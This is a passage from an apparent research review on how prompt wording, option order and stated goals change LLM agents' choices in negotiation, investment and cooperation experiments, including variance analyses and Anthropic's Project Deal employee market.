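The prompts also change how the models rank in willingness to accept a loss. From most to least willing, the order is A, C, B under prompt 1, A, B, C under prompt 2 and C, A, B under prompt 3. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures this instability with the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, which is 1 when the order never changes. In the invented example, it is 0.17.

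Actual rankings of models can change with the prompt on one task and stay the same on another. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to grade four others under five paraphrased prompts. The four models' positions changed in 43.3% of prompt comparisons when it graded factual answers and in none when it graded dialogue.

### Treating the prompts as a sample

A firm that buys an agent probably won't use an experiment's exact prompts. It wants to know how the agent will behave under any reasonable prompt its staff write, so the tested prompts are useful mainly as a sample of those prompts. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applies this idea when calculating error bars, treating prompts as a random sample but models as fixed, since evaluators usually choose models deliberately.

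For one model's average over P prompts with n runs each, a simplified version of the calculation is:

(standard error)² = variance between prompts / P + run-to-run variance / (P × n)

Running the same prompts more times reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of prompts. Model C's rates on the three prompts were 20%, 0% and 40%. Their standard deviation is 20 points, so the standard error of their average is about 20/√3, or 11.5 points. Pooling the model's 300 runs and ignoring the prompts would give a standard error of 2.3 points, which is too low. If other prompts varied as much as these three, spreading the same 300 runs over 25 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points.

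Messing demonstrated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. He replaced the human voters with language-model judges and calculated 95% confidence intervals, each from a single judge and prompt. With 2,000 matches, those intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with fewer matches, because extra matches narrowed the interval around an estimate specific to one judge and one prompt.

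Treating prompts as a sample also changes what we can conclude about the models from the invented table. Dividing the model's 600 by its two independent comparisons gives 300, and dividing the interaction's 1,200 by its four also gives 300. If the three models had no lasting differences and each reacted in its own way to whichever prompts came up, we would expect their averages to differ by about this much. The table is therefore poor evidence for a stable ranking of all three. It does suggest a stable difference between A and B, because A accepts exactly 20 points more than B under every prompt.

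For agents, Messing counts the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and message format, as part of the prompt. He reanalysed results for 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The published error bars did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing included the variation from models reacting differently to different harnesses, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

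### Choosing equivalent wordings

Messing's work follows earlier research on prompt sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that formatting choices alone could produce a 76-point spread in accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, called on evaluators to use many prompts instead of one.

Using many prompts doesn't help if the evaluator picks the ones that give a preferred result. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can compare it, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Selecting prompts to favour one model could move any of the six into first place, including models that came last in the default evaluation. An experimenter should therefore choose the prompts before seeing any results, preferably at random from a larger pool, and test every model on all of them.

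The experimenter should also run the cells in random order. Otherwise, if a provider updates a model halfway through, the update could look like an effect of the wordings tested later. Haase and colleagues list version changes and server load among the factors they could not separate from ordinary randomness.

The wordings also have to describe the same decision. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent if their actions correspond one to one and every combination of corresponding actions leads to the same payoffs.

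Wording can hint at how the agent should act even when payoffs are equal, as with the buyer called "your partner". Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues apply their definition to a comparison between a business meeting and a conversation between friends who aim for a compromise. The payoffs are the same, but mentioning a compromise comes close to instructing the agent to seek one. An experimenter could catch such hints by showing each wording to people who don't know the study's purpose. These readers would calculate what each option pays and write down anything else they infer about the counterparty or the goal.

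Messing adds that equivalent prompts must keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. By this standard, Ge and colleagues produce an equivalent prompt when they reorder the options, but not when they ask for a mathematical explanation.

One faulty prompt can greatly inflate the share of variance attributed to prompts. Messing tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, using five versions of the prompt. The fifth omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were too long and the software cut them off. Messing excluded that version, and prompts then accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70%.

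### Option order and missing answers

Suppose an agent always chooses the first option. It will accept every losing offer when "accept" comes before "refuse" and none when the order is reversed. An experiment that uses only one order will measure an acceptance rate of either 100% or 0%. Using both orders equally often gives 50%, which looks like indecision, so the experimenter also has to report the results for each order separately.

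Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found this pattern in a small Qwen3 model. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline that only the six-month payment could meet. The model chose the late payment 47–53% of the time because it was responding to the positions of the options, not because it was uncertain between them. Changing the label format had almost no effect. Labels could still matter for another model, so an experiment on losses should vary them too, for example by swapping which option is "A" and which is "B".

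Missing answers can also look like good decisions. If the software counts only acceptances, an agent that declines to take part or replies in the wrong format will seem to avoid every loss. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when measuring how much models' survey answers varied. If a model gave fewer than two valid answers, the study recorded its run-to-run variation as undefined instead of zero, so that refusals would not be mistaken for perfect stability.

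Ge and colleagues calculated choice rates from valid answers only, which is reasonable if invalid answers are rare. But if one wording produces many more invalid answers than another, the remaining answers may not be comparable, so researchers need to count invalid answers separately for each cell.

### Keeping the counterparty the same

When a model negotiates against a copy of itself, changing the model changes both sides of the deal. In experiments by Liang and Xu, GPT-5.2 as a buyer captured 37.9% of the profit against itself and 54.7% against the flagship models from Google and Alibaba. Its share therefore depended on its opponent as well as on its own behavior.

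*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine language models in small simulated markets, where each model negotiated for 40 simulated days in each role. Every model faced the same four types of counterparty and the same three rivals, all of them conventional programs, so differences between the models' results did not come from differences in whom they faced. The study measured match rates, margins and profits, but not whether the models accepted losing offers.

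Even a fixed program may make different offers to different agents, because it responds to what they do. If one wording leads an agent to concede early, the program might press for more, and the agent would face more losing offers. An experimenter can isolate the decision to accept by writing the earlier conversation and giving every model the same history and final offer. This method doesn't test how an agent's own behaviour leads it into a bad position, so full negotiations are still worth running separately.

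### Why the shares depend on what was tested

If we drop model C from the invented table, the shares change even though models A and B behave exactly as before. Prompt 2 raises the rates of both remaining models by 10 points, and prompt 3 lowers both by 10. The model now accounts for 600 of a total of 1,000, the interaction for nothing and the prompt for 400, so the prompt's share has risen from zero to 40%.

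The choice of which prompts to test matters just as much. In Haase and colleagues' study, the model accounted for 40.9% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the prompt for 36.4%, the interaction between them for 12.1% and noise for 10.6%. Much of the prompt's share came from prompts that changed the instructions to ask for a different approach, such as one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Four of the ten prompts made only minor changes, such as rephrasing or adding typing errors, and they scored about the same as the original. The 36.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how much equivalent rewordings matter.

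The shares of variance also depend on which outcome the researchers measure. For the number of ideas in the same responses, the prompt accounted for only 4.2% of the variance, the model for 51.3% and noise for 33.7%. The shares could also differ between an agent's loss-acceptance rate and its average profit, so researchers can't assume that the results for one apply to the other.

A factor's reported share of variance sometimes covers only the variance that the analysis explained. Liang and Xu report that the patience settings in their prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how buyers and sellers divided the gains. But the full analysis explained only 15.4% of the total variance, so patience accounted for about 13.8% of the total. The analysis grouped models by tier and not by provider, which left the large differences between providers in the unexplained variance. It also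 excluded deals in which either side lost money, because a share of the gains makes little sense when one side has a loss. The 90% figure therefore does not measure how much of the variation in those deals came from the prompt.

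## Do choices change when only the wording changes?

Rewording a prompt changes some models' choices a lot and others' very little. The effect tends to be small when one option is plainly better, and larger when the options are close in value or the prompt doesn't specify the agent's goal. Most of the evidence comes from investments, votes and games, and it is more informative about how wording affects choices in general than about how it affects losses.

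### Measuring a model's attitude to risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose one investment portfolio from each pair. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18%, and standard deviations, which measure risk, ranged from 10% to 55%. The models could answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning first. The prompt didn't say how much risk the investor would accept, so the answers show how each model chooses without that information. The study didn't measure accepted losses or bargaining shares.

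A language model writes its reply in small units called tokens. Before writing one, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The odds of answering A instead of B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature)

Buchanan and Foster set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to 1. At that setting, a gap of 0.7 between two scores means odds of about 2 to 1. They read the scores directly from seven models with publicly available weights. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated the odds by asking each question 20 times.

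To turn the odds into a measure of risk aversion, they assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A higher β means that the model gives up more return to avoid risk. Suppose portfolio A offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B offers 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The term in brackets is 125 for A and 1,369 for B. B therefore adds 7 percentage points of return and 1,244 units of risk, so a model prefers A if its β is above 7/1,244, or about 0.0056. β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011 across the 12 models, so some would prefer A and others B.

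### Are the choices consistent?

An estimate of β means little if the choices it is based on contradict one another, so Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed options | 0.76–1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
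| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | 0.86–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.00–0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.12–0.92 |

Transitivity matters most for an agent that trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, holds A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. A counterparty offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts all three swaps and ends up with A again, but $3 poorer. Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster cite it as a way for a counterparty to take a principal's money.

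Such cycles were rare. Four models had none, Claude 4.5 Haiku had them in about 14% of the sets of three portfolios that could reveal one, and the other models had them in fewer than 5%. Some of Haiku's cycles may be due to chance, because the researchers inferred each of its preferences from 25 answers. If a model had a 52% chance of choosing one portfolio over another, most of its 25 answers would favor the other portfolio about 42% of the time. The researchers never charged the models for a swap, so we don't know whether any model would have paid for a series of swaps that led back to the portfolio it started with.

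The models did much worse when offered a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to the other two. The addition should not have affected the choice between the original two, but Google's Gemma 4 scored only 0.12, which corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between them. A change that large would turn a preference of 4 to 1 into roughly 1 to 4. But it would reduce a preference of 100 to 1 only to about 7 to 1, so the model would still usually choose the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences is not.

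### One choice in three wordings

Buchanan and Foster also gave the seven open-weight models two other versions of the prompt. One set out the same figures as a terse list, and the other replaced words with synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". Neither changed the returns, the risks or the options, although the terse version no longer asked for the portfolio "you prefer". The table shows each model's β, multiplied by 1,000.

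| Model | Original | Terse list | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

In the example with returns of 5% and 12%, a model prefers the safer portfolio if the model's figure in the table is above 5.6. Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 do so under the original wording, but only Gemma 2 does under the terse wording, and only Llama 3.1 8B does with the synonyms. Ministral 3's estimated chance of choosing the safer portfolio falls from 67% under the original wording to 45% under the terse one.

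The models' ranking also changes. Llama 3.1 8B is the second most risk-averse of the seven under the original wording, the least risk-averse under the terse wording, and the most risk-averse with the synonyms. The average rank correlation between pairs of wordings is only about 0.23.

The model accounts for about 30% of the variation in these 21 estimates, the prompt for 20% and the interaction between them for 50%. But most of the instability comes from Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Without them, the model's share rises to 73% and the interaction's falls to 18%.

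Those two models also responded most weakly to the contents of the portfolios. Under the original wording, one extra point of V raised the log odds by 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10 for Ministral 3, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. Because β is the ratio of a model's response to risk to its response to return, a small change in either response can change β a lot when both are weak. These models may therefore have hardly had a settled attitude to risk, rather than switching from one attitude to another when the wording changed.

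All seven models scored 1.00 for monotonicity under all three wordings, meaning that no rewording made a model favour a portfolio that was worse in both respects. This is encouraging for an agent that has to refuse $70 for a part that costs $80, since refusing is just as clearly better. The result is less encouraging for contracts with uncertain demand, because an agent may have only a rough idea of whether the deal makes money.

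Training can also reduce the influence of presentation. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, and penalized it for responding to an option's position. On portfolios not seen in training, its estimated β came within 0.0001 of each target. Its score for treating identical portfolios alike rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 in both cases. The published tests of the trained models used the original wording, so they don't show whether the new preferences would hold with the terse list or the synonyms.

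### Does it matter which option comes first?

Buchanan and Foster measured position bias by presenting each pair of portfolios in both orders. Suppose the log-odds of the model's choice favour portfolio A by 1.5 when A comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second. The average, (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0, reflects the contents of the portfolios. Half the difference, (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, reflects the advantage of coming first.

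The open-weight models sometimes chose the same position when the two portfolios swapped places, which means that position decided the result. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the estimated preferences made the two portfolios equally attractive. For equally attractive portfolios, the rate ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

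The direction of the bias also varied between sets of portfolios. Qwen3 8B leaned towards the first option in the main set but towards the second in portfolios drawn at random. Correcting for a constant preference for the first option would therefore have made the model's results on the random set worse.

When four of the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, their position bias grew. Some also responded more strongly to returns, so it is fairest to compare the bias in terms of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without an explanation and about 14 points with one. The bias also grew by this measure in the other three models, though in Qwen3 8B it switched to favoring the second option. All four models are small, and the result may not extend to models trained to reason at length.

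Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the small Qwen3 model $20,000 sooner or a larger payment later, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. The model chose based on the options' positions, both when the later payment was $100,000 and when it was $500,000. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the researchers swapped the options. It seems to have relied on position when it had to work out what the deadline implied.

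The same team gave the investment test to 29 other models. Only some proprietary models chose the on-time payment at least 95% of the time: the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. But the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away. When the payment is late, the principal misses out on $20,000 it could have had by the deadline, but it doesn't make a loss, because it starts with nothing and pays nothing.

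Labels had little effect on that Qwen3 model, and Buchanan and Foster also found no meaningful difference when they replaced "A" and "B" with randomly chosen labels. The language of the prompt can matter much more, as it did for trade-offs between money and inconvenience in *Cash or Comfort?*. If the same holds for purchasing, a firm that tests its agent only in English knows little about how the agent will deal with suppliers in other languages.

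### A vote with two descriptions

The largest effect of wording comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, in which 82 models each chose A or B in a vote that determined whether people survived. One prompt emphasized the individual: anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. The other emphasized the group: if most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the group wording.

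The study describes the two prompts as logically equivalent. They are if the reader fills in what each leaves out.

| Your vote and the result | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, and A wins | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, and B wins | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B, and A wins | You die | You die |
| You choose B, and B wins | Not stated | You survive |
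| Exact tie | A-voters survive; B-voters not stated | Not stated |

The individual wording states that A is always safe, while the group wording leaves the reader to infer it. Most readers would infer that a voter survives in the first and fourth rows, because neither prompt mentions any other danger. The group wording also gives no rule for a tie, although the study's check of equivalence assumes that everyone survives one. It doesn't specify who is voting either, whereas the individual wording opens by stating that every living human must choose. A model that imagines a different group of voters could reasonably expect a different result.

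The prompts are therefore not equivalent by the stricter standard that Sher and McKenzie proposed for framing effects in people. A fairer test would state the voters, all four outcomes and the rule for a tie in both prompts, and vary only the order or emphasis. I expect some of the 64-point gap would remain, because the unstated outcomes are easy to infer, but we can't tell how much from the published results.

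Choosing B isn't necessarily a mistake either. A voter who cares only about surviving should choose A under both wordings, since A is never more dangerous, but a voter who also cares about others may choose B in the hope that it wins and nobody dies. Neither prompt specifies which goal to adopt. The models were also voting on imaginary lives rather than money.

Model families reacted very differently to the change from individual to group wording. The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models and from 0% to 85% for Meta's Llama models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models were the most likely to choose B under the individual wording and the least likely under the group wording, so testing with only one prompt would have given opposite impressions of them depending on the prompt. This result rests on only three models and 60 votes per prompt.

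The published figures understate how much the wording changed Claude models' choices. These models gave invalid answers in at least a quarter of their trials under each wording, and the figures count those answers as votes for neither option, so the share choosing B rises only from 0% to 71%. Counting only valid answers, Claude models chose A all 210 times under the individual wording and B all 200 times under the group wording.

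### Similar or different?

Some recent models respond much more consistently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an example of this game, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

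The researchers told each agent how similar its counterpart was, from 0% to 100%. Similarity can make cooperation worthwhile if the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the counterpart will do. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to the counterpart making the same choice, and otherwise expects it to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3s dollars on average and defecting is worth $1, so on this reasoning the agent should cooperate when s is above one third. Many philosophers and game theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

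Six of the nine models defected every time at 0% similarity and cooperated every time at 100%, with cooperation rising in between. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and less and less as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every similarity level. The study did not measure accepted losses or shares of a bargain.

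Kundu and colleagues then varied the payoffs, the game and the wording for five of the nine models. One change described how different the agents were instead of how similar. If the two scores add up to 100%, then 80% similar and 20% different mean the same thing. Some models behaved consistently across all these variations, but others cooperated significantly less often when the prompt described differences.

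This is good evidence that sensitivity to framing is not universal, but with only ten samples of each decision, moderate framing effects could easily go unnoticed. GPT-5.4 mini also defected at every level of similarity, so describing the same score in terms of differences could hardly have made it cooperate less.

Merely mentioning similarity can also change agents' choices. When the prompt didn't mention it, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated, although the payoffs were the same. They may have inferred that someone had assessed the two agents because they were alike, or that the prompt's author wanted them to consider similarity. A prompt that calls a buyer "your partner" could influence a seller's agent in a similar way.

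### Do agents pay when paying can only cost them money?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an accepted loss. In its game, six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and never gets them back. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

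When p is zero, contributing is pointless. A player that pays nothing is certain to keep 40 units, while one that pays 2 units every round keeps 20. The 20 units it pays don't help anyone else, so neither caution nor generosity can justify contributing. Contributing is much like taking a loss-making deal, although no counterparty has made the player an offer.

The researchers tested five models, with six copies of the same model in each game. In their original prompt, they called the pool a "climate account" and the possible loss a "disaster", and wrote that the group "must" reach 120. They also stated twice that 2 units per player per round would be enough. They did not tell the players what to aim for.

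The neutral version replaced the word "must" and the references to climate and disaster, but kept the hints about an equal split. Another version added an opening statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered to it. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units, when the risk was zero.

| Model | Original | Neutral wording | Neutral wording with cash goal |
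|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

At zero risk, when contributing gained them nothing, four of the five models still contributed heavily under the original prompt, and the neutral wording hardly reduced their contributions. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing under either prompt. The difference between Luna and the other four was therefore stable across a fairly substantial change of wording, at least at this risk level.

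Stating the goal had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying, and Qwen3-235B paid far less. This looks more like a response to an instruction than a framing effect. The original prompt said the group must reach 120 and never told players to maximize their own cash, so an agent could have thought its task was to reach the target. The neutral prompt dropped "must" but gave no other goal. Contributing at zero risk clearly cost players money, but whether it was an error depends on what the principal wanted.

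Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal, and they didn't tell any players to maximize their group's total payoff. That instruction would help separate the effect of stating a goal from the effect of asking for selfishness, since contributing at zero risk reduces the group's total as well.

With the cash goal and a 10% risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units each, while GPT-5.6 Luna's average fell to 7.7. A player in a group that contributes nothing has a 90% chance of keeping all 40 units, so it keeps 36 on average. A player that contributes 20 in a group that reaches the target is certain to keep the other 20. An extremely cautious player might give up half its money to avoid a 10% chance of losing it all, so the results at zero risk are better evidence of needless contributions.

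In separate calls that didn't affect the game, the researchers also asked the agents whether contributing the equal share or nothing paid better on average at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk rose, yet they contributed almost the same amount at every level. Miscalculation therefore poorly explains their contributions. But the prompt in these games didn't state a cash goal, so the agents could have known which choice paid better without aiming to earn more.

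### Rewordings that change the outcome

The effect of the hints about an equal split is harder to classify. An agent can work out the figure of 2 units by dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds, so deleting the hints removes a suggestion about how to play but no fact about the game. Huynh and colleagues tested the version without hints at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, but not at zero, so we don't know whether the hints encouraged the pointless payments.

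Three models contributed about the same without the hints. Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units. Its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, but its expected payoff halved, from 10.8 to 5.2 units, because it contributed far more than necessary. Grok 4.20's average rose from 35.3 units to all 40, so its groups reached the target in every game but had almost nothing left to protect.

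Two other versions reworded the original prompt but kept all its rules and hints, one in plain language and the other in a formal, legalistic style. Of the study's rewordings, these come closest to changing only the wording. At risks of 10% and 90%, four models' average contributions changed by one unit or less, which strongly supports stability in those models.

An agent's average contribution can stay stable across wordings while its behaviour changes in an important way. A group needs an average contribution of 20 units per player to reach the target, and below that all its members may lose everything. Under the original prompt, Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left its groups just short. Its players skipped the last payment 97% of the time under the original prompt, 57% under the plain rewording and 100% under the formal one,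 but its average contribution stayed between 18.0 and 19.4 units.

Rewording the prompt in a formal style changed Grok 4.20's spending far more than stating its goal explicitly did. Its average fell from 35.1 units under the original prompt to 20.6 under the formal one, which would leave a player with about 19 units instead of 5 if the target was met. Grok appears to overpay far more than any other model under the original prompt, but it looks much like the rest under the formal one. When the researchers told it that only its own cash mattered, at the same levels of risk, its average fell by just 2 units from the neutral version.

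## Do instructions to bargain harder change the results?

Telling an agent to be tough or friendly has had little visible effect on prices, while changing its stated goal or forbidding a specific action has had large effects. People who ask an agent to "bargain harder" probably want something between these, a change in its offers as well as its wording. The evidence that such requests achieve little comes mainly from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) and is weaker than it first appears.

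An agent that changes its behavior when told to bargain harder is responding to a different instruction, not showing a framing effect. Its response still matters to a principal choosing between replacing the model and rewriting the prompt.

### A market among colleagues

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person's answers shaped their agent's system prompt. Each person had $100 to spend, and the agents made every deal without consulting anyone.

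The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods based on the results of one all-Opus run, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Some participants asked for a friendly approach and others for an aggressive one. One told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The table compares the effect of the model with the effect of aggressive instructions. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published estimates and p-values assuming roughly normal errors.

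| Comparison | Outcome | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller | Price | +$2.68 | +$0.26 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as buyer | Price | −$2.45 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller | Chance of selling an item | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Aggressive instructions, as seller | Price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.76 to +$2.66 |
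| Aggressive instructions, as buyer | Price | +$0.56 | −$3.33 to +$4.45 |
| Aggressive instructions, as seller | Chance of selling an item | +5.2 points | −7.7 to +18.1 points |

The model's effect on price was substantial for a market with a median price of $12. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other sellers' items, but aggressive sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that model quality "mattered much more" than the instructions, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that the instructions "barely mattered".

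### What a non-significant effect leaves open

The data are compatible with aggressive instructions having no effect on what buyers paid, but also with the instructions saving buyers $3.33, which is more than the estimated saving from using Opus. The estimated effects of aggression and Opus on what buyers paid differ by $3.01, with a standard error of roughly $2.20 if their errors are independent, so chance could explain the difference. The estimated effect of aggression on the likelihood of a sale is almost as large as the effect of the model.

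The comparison between models is more precise than the comparison between bargaining styles because it uses the same items. A bicycle sold through Opus in one run can be compared with the same bicycle sold through Haiku in another. But each participant kept the same instructions in all four runs, so measuring the effect of style requires comparing different people, and more runs would not have added any people to that comparison.

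Aggressive buyers may also have bought different things from other buyers. Anthropic's estimate for buyers adjusts for the seller but not for the item, so it might compare an aggressive buyer of a snowboard with a friendly buyer of a paperback from the same seller. If people bargained harder for expensive items, the estimate would understate how much aggressive bargaining saved them.

Claude read the interviews and decided which instructions counted as aggressive. Labeling mistakes would usually make the effect look smaller. For example, if a fifth of the people under each label belonged under the other, a true difference of $5 would appear as $3.

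The adjustment for asking prices is harder to judge, because the asking price was part of the participant's instructions to the agent. Suppose the owner of a lamp could tell her agent to ask for either $40 or $60. If the higher figure led to a better price, the prompt would have changed the result, and adjusting for the asking price would hide the change. But people may have asked for more because their belongings were worth more, in which case the extra $6 would have little to do with the prompt. We can't separate these explanations without varying the asking price for the same item.

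The published estimate for sellers is also hard to interpret. Anthropic describes the outcome as the fraction the agent captured of the gap between the asking price and the minimum price, but reports the result in dollars.

Some of Opus's advantage may have come from decisions that a principal could specify in a prompt. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. A Haiku agent told to ask $60 might have done better, but it might also have lowered its price later or found no buyer.

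The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up that persona throughout its posts and negotiations. But an agent can talk like a cowboy without changing its offers, so this doesn't show that it would follow an instruction to lowball. Comparing the agents' opening offers would show whether aggressive instructions changed their bargaining or only their language.

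A better test would randomly assign bargaining styles. With four runs, each person's agent could bargain hard in two and be friendly in the other two, with the same items and price limits throughout. Testing each style with both Haiku and Opus would also show whether the two models respond differently to the instructions.

The market experiment didn't include a measure of how often agents made deals at a loss. Counting sales below the sellers' stated minimum prices would have been a useful start. It is harder to establish what an item was worth to a buyer. For example, one agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned, and the second one may have been worth less to him than it cost.

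Principals may not notice when their agents do badly. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So principals who judge an instruction by how satisfied they are with the deals may learn little about whether it helped.

### When people write the strategy

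*Agentic Interactions* by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found larger effects from prompts. People's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with this finding. Liang and Xu say the study kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote the prompts, and that the agents' results amplified the differences between those people.

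The 2026 version of the negotiation competition by Vaccaro and colleagues grew to 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. Vaccaro and colleagues again identified prompt strategy as a central influence on results. The number of negotiations makes each prompt's average quite precise, but conclusions about what makes a good prompt still depend on a sample of 286 writers.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the results from the employee market. Competitors wrote prompts to beat other people's agents, while Claude wrote the employees' prompts from short interviews, so the competition probably contained a much wider range of strategies. A whole prompt can also make a large difference even if sorting prompts into "aggressive" and "not aggressive" predicts very little.

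A harsher tone also may not help. Liang and Xu report that Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm language had an important effect on results in open-ended negotiations. An aggressive prompt might lead to better opening offers but worse messages, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

### Telling agents how patient to be

Telling agents how patient to be has a clearer effect on how they divide profit. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the prompts gave each side a discount factor, δ, and told the agents to maximize their profit multiplied by δ once for each round after the first. A $1,000 profit agreed in the third round counts as $810 with a δ of 0.9 and $160 with a δ of 0.4.

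In theory, the side that loses less by waiting should get more of the profit. If both sides know all the relevant facts and the buyer makes the first offer, the standard solution gives the buyer this share:

buyer's share = (1 − δ of seller) / (1 − δ of buyer × δ of seller)

A buyer with a δ of 0.9 facing a seller with a δ of 0.4 should get 0.6/0.64, or about 94%. With the two δ values reversed, the buyer should get 0.1/0.64, or about 16%.

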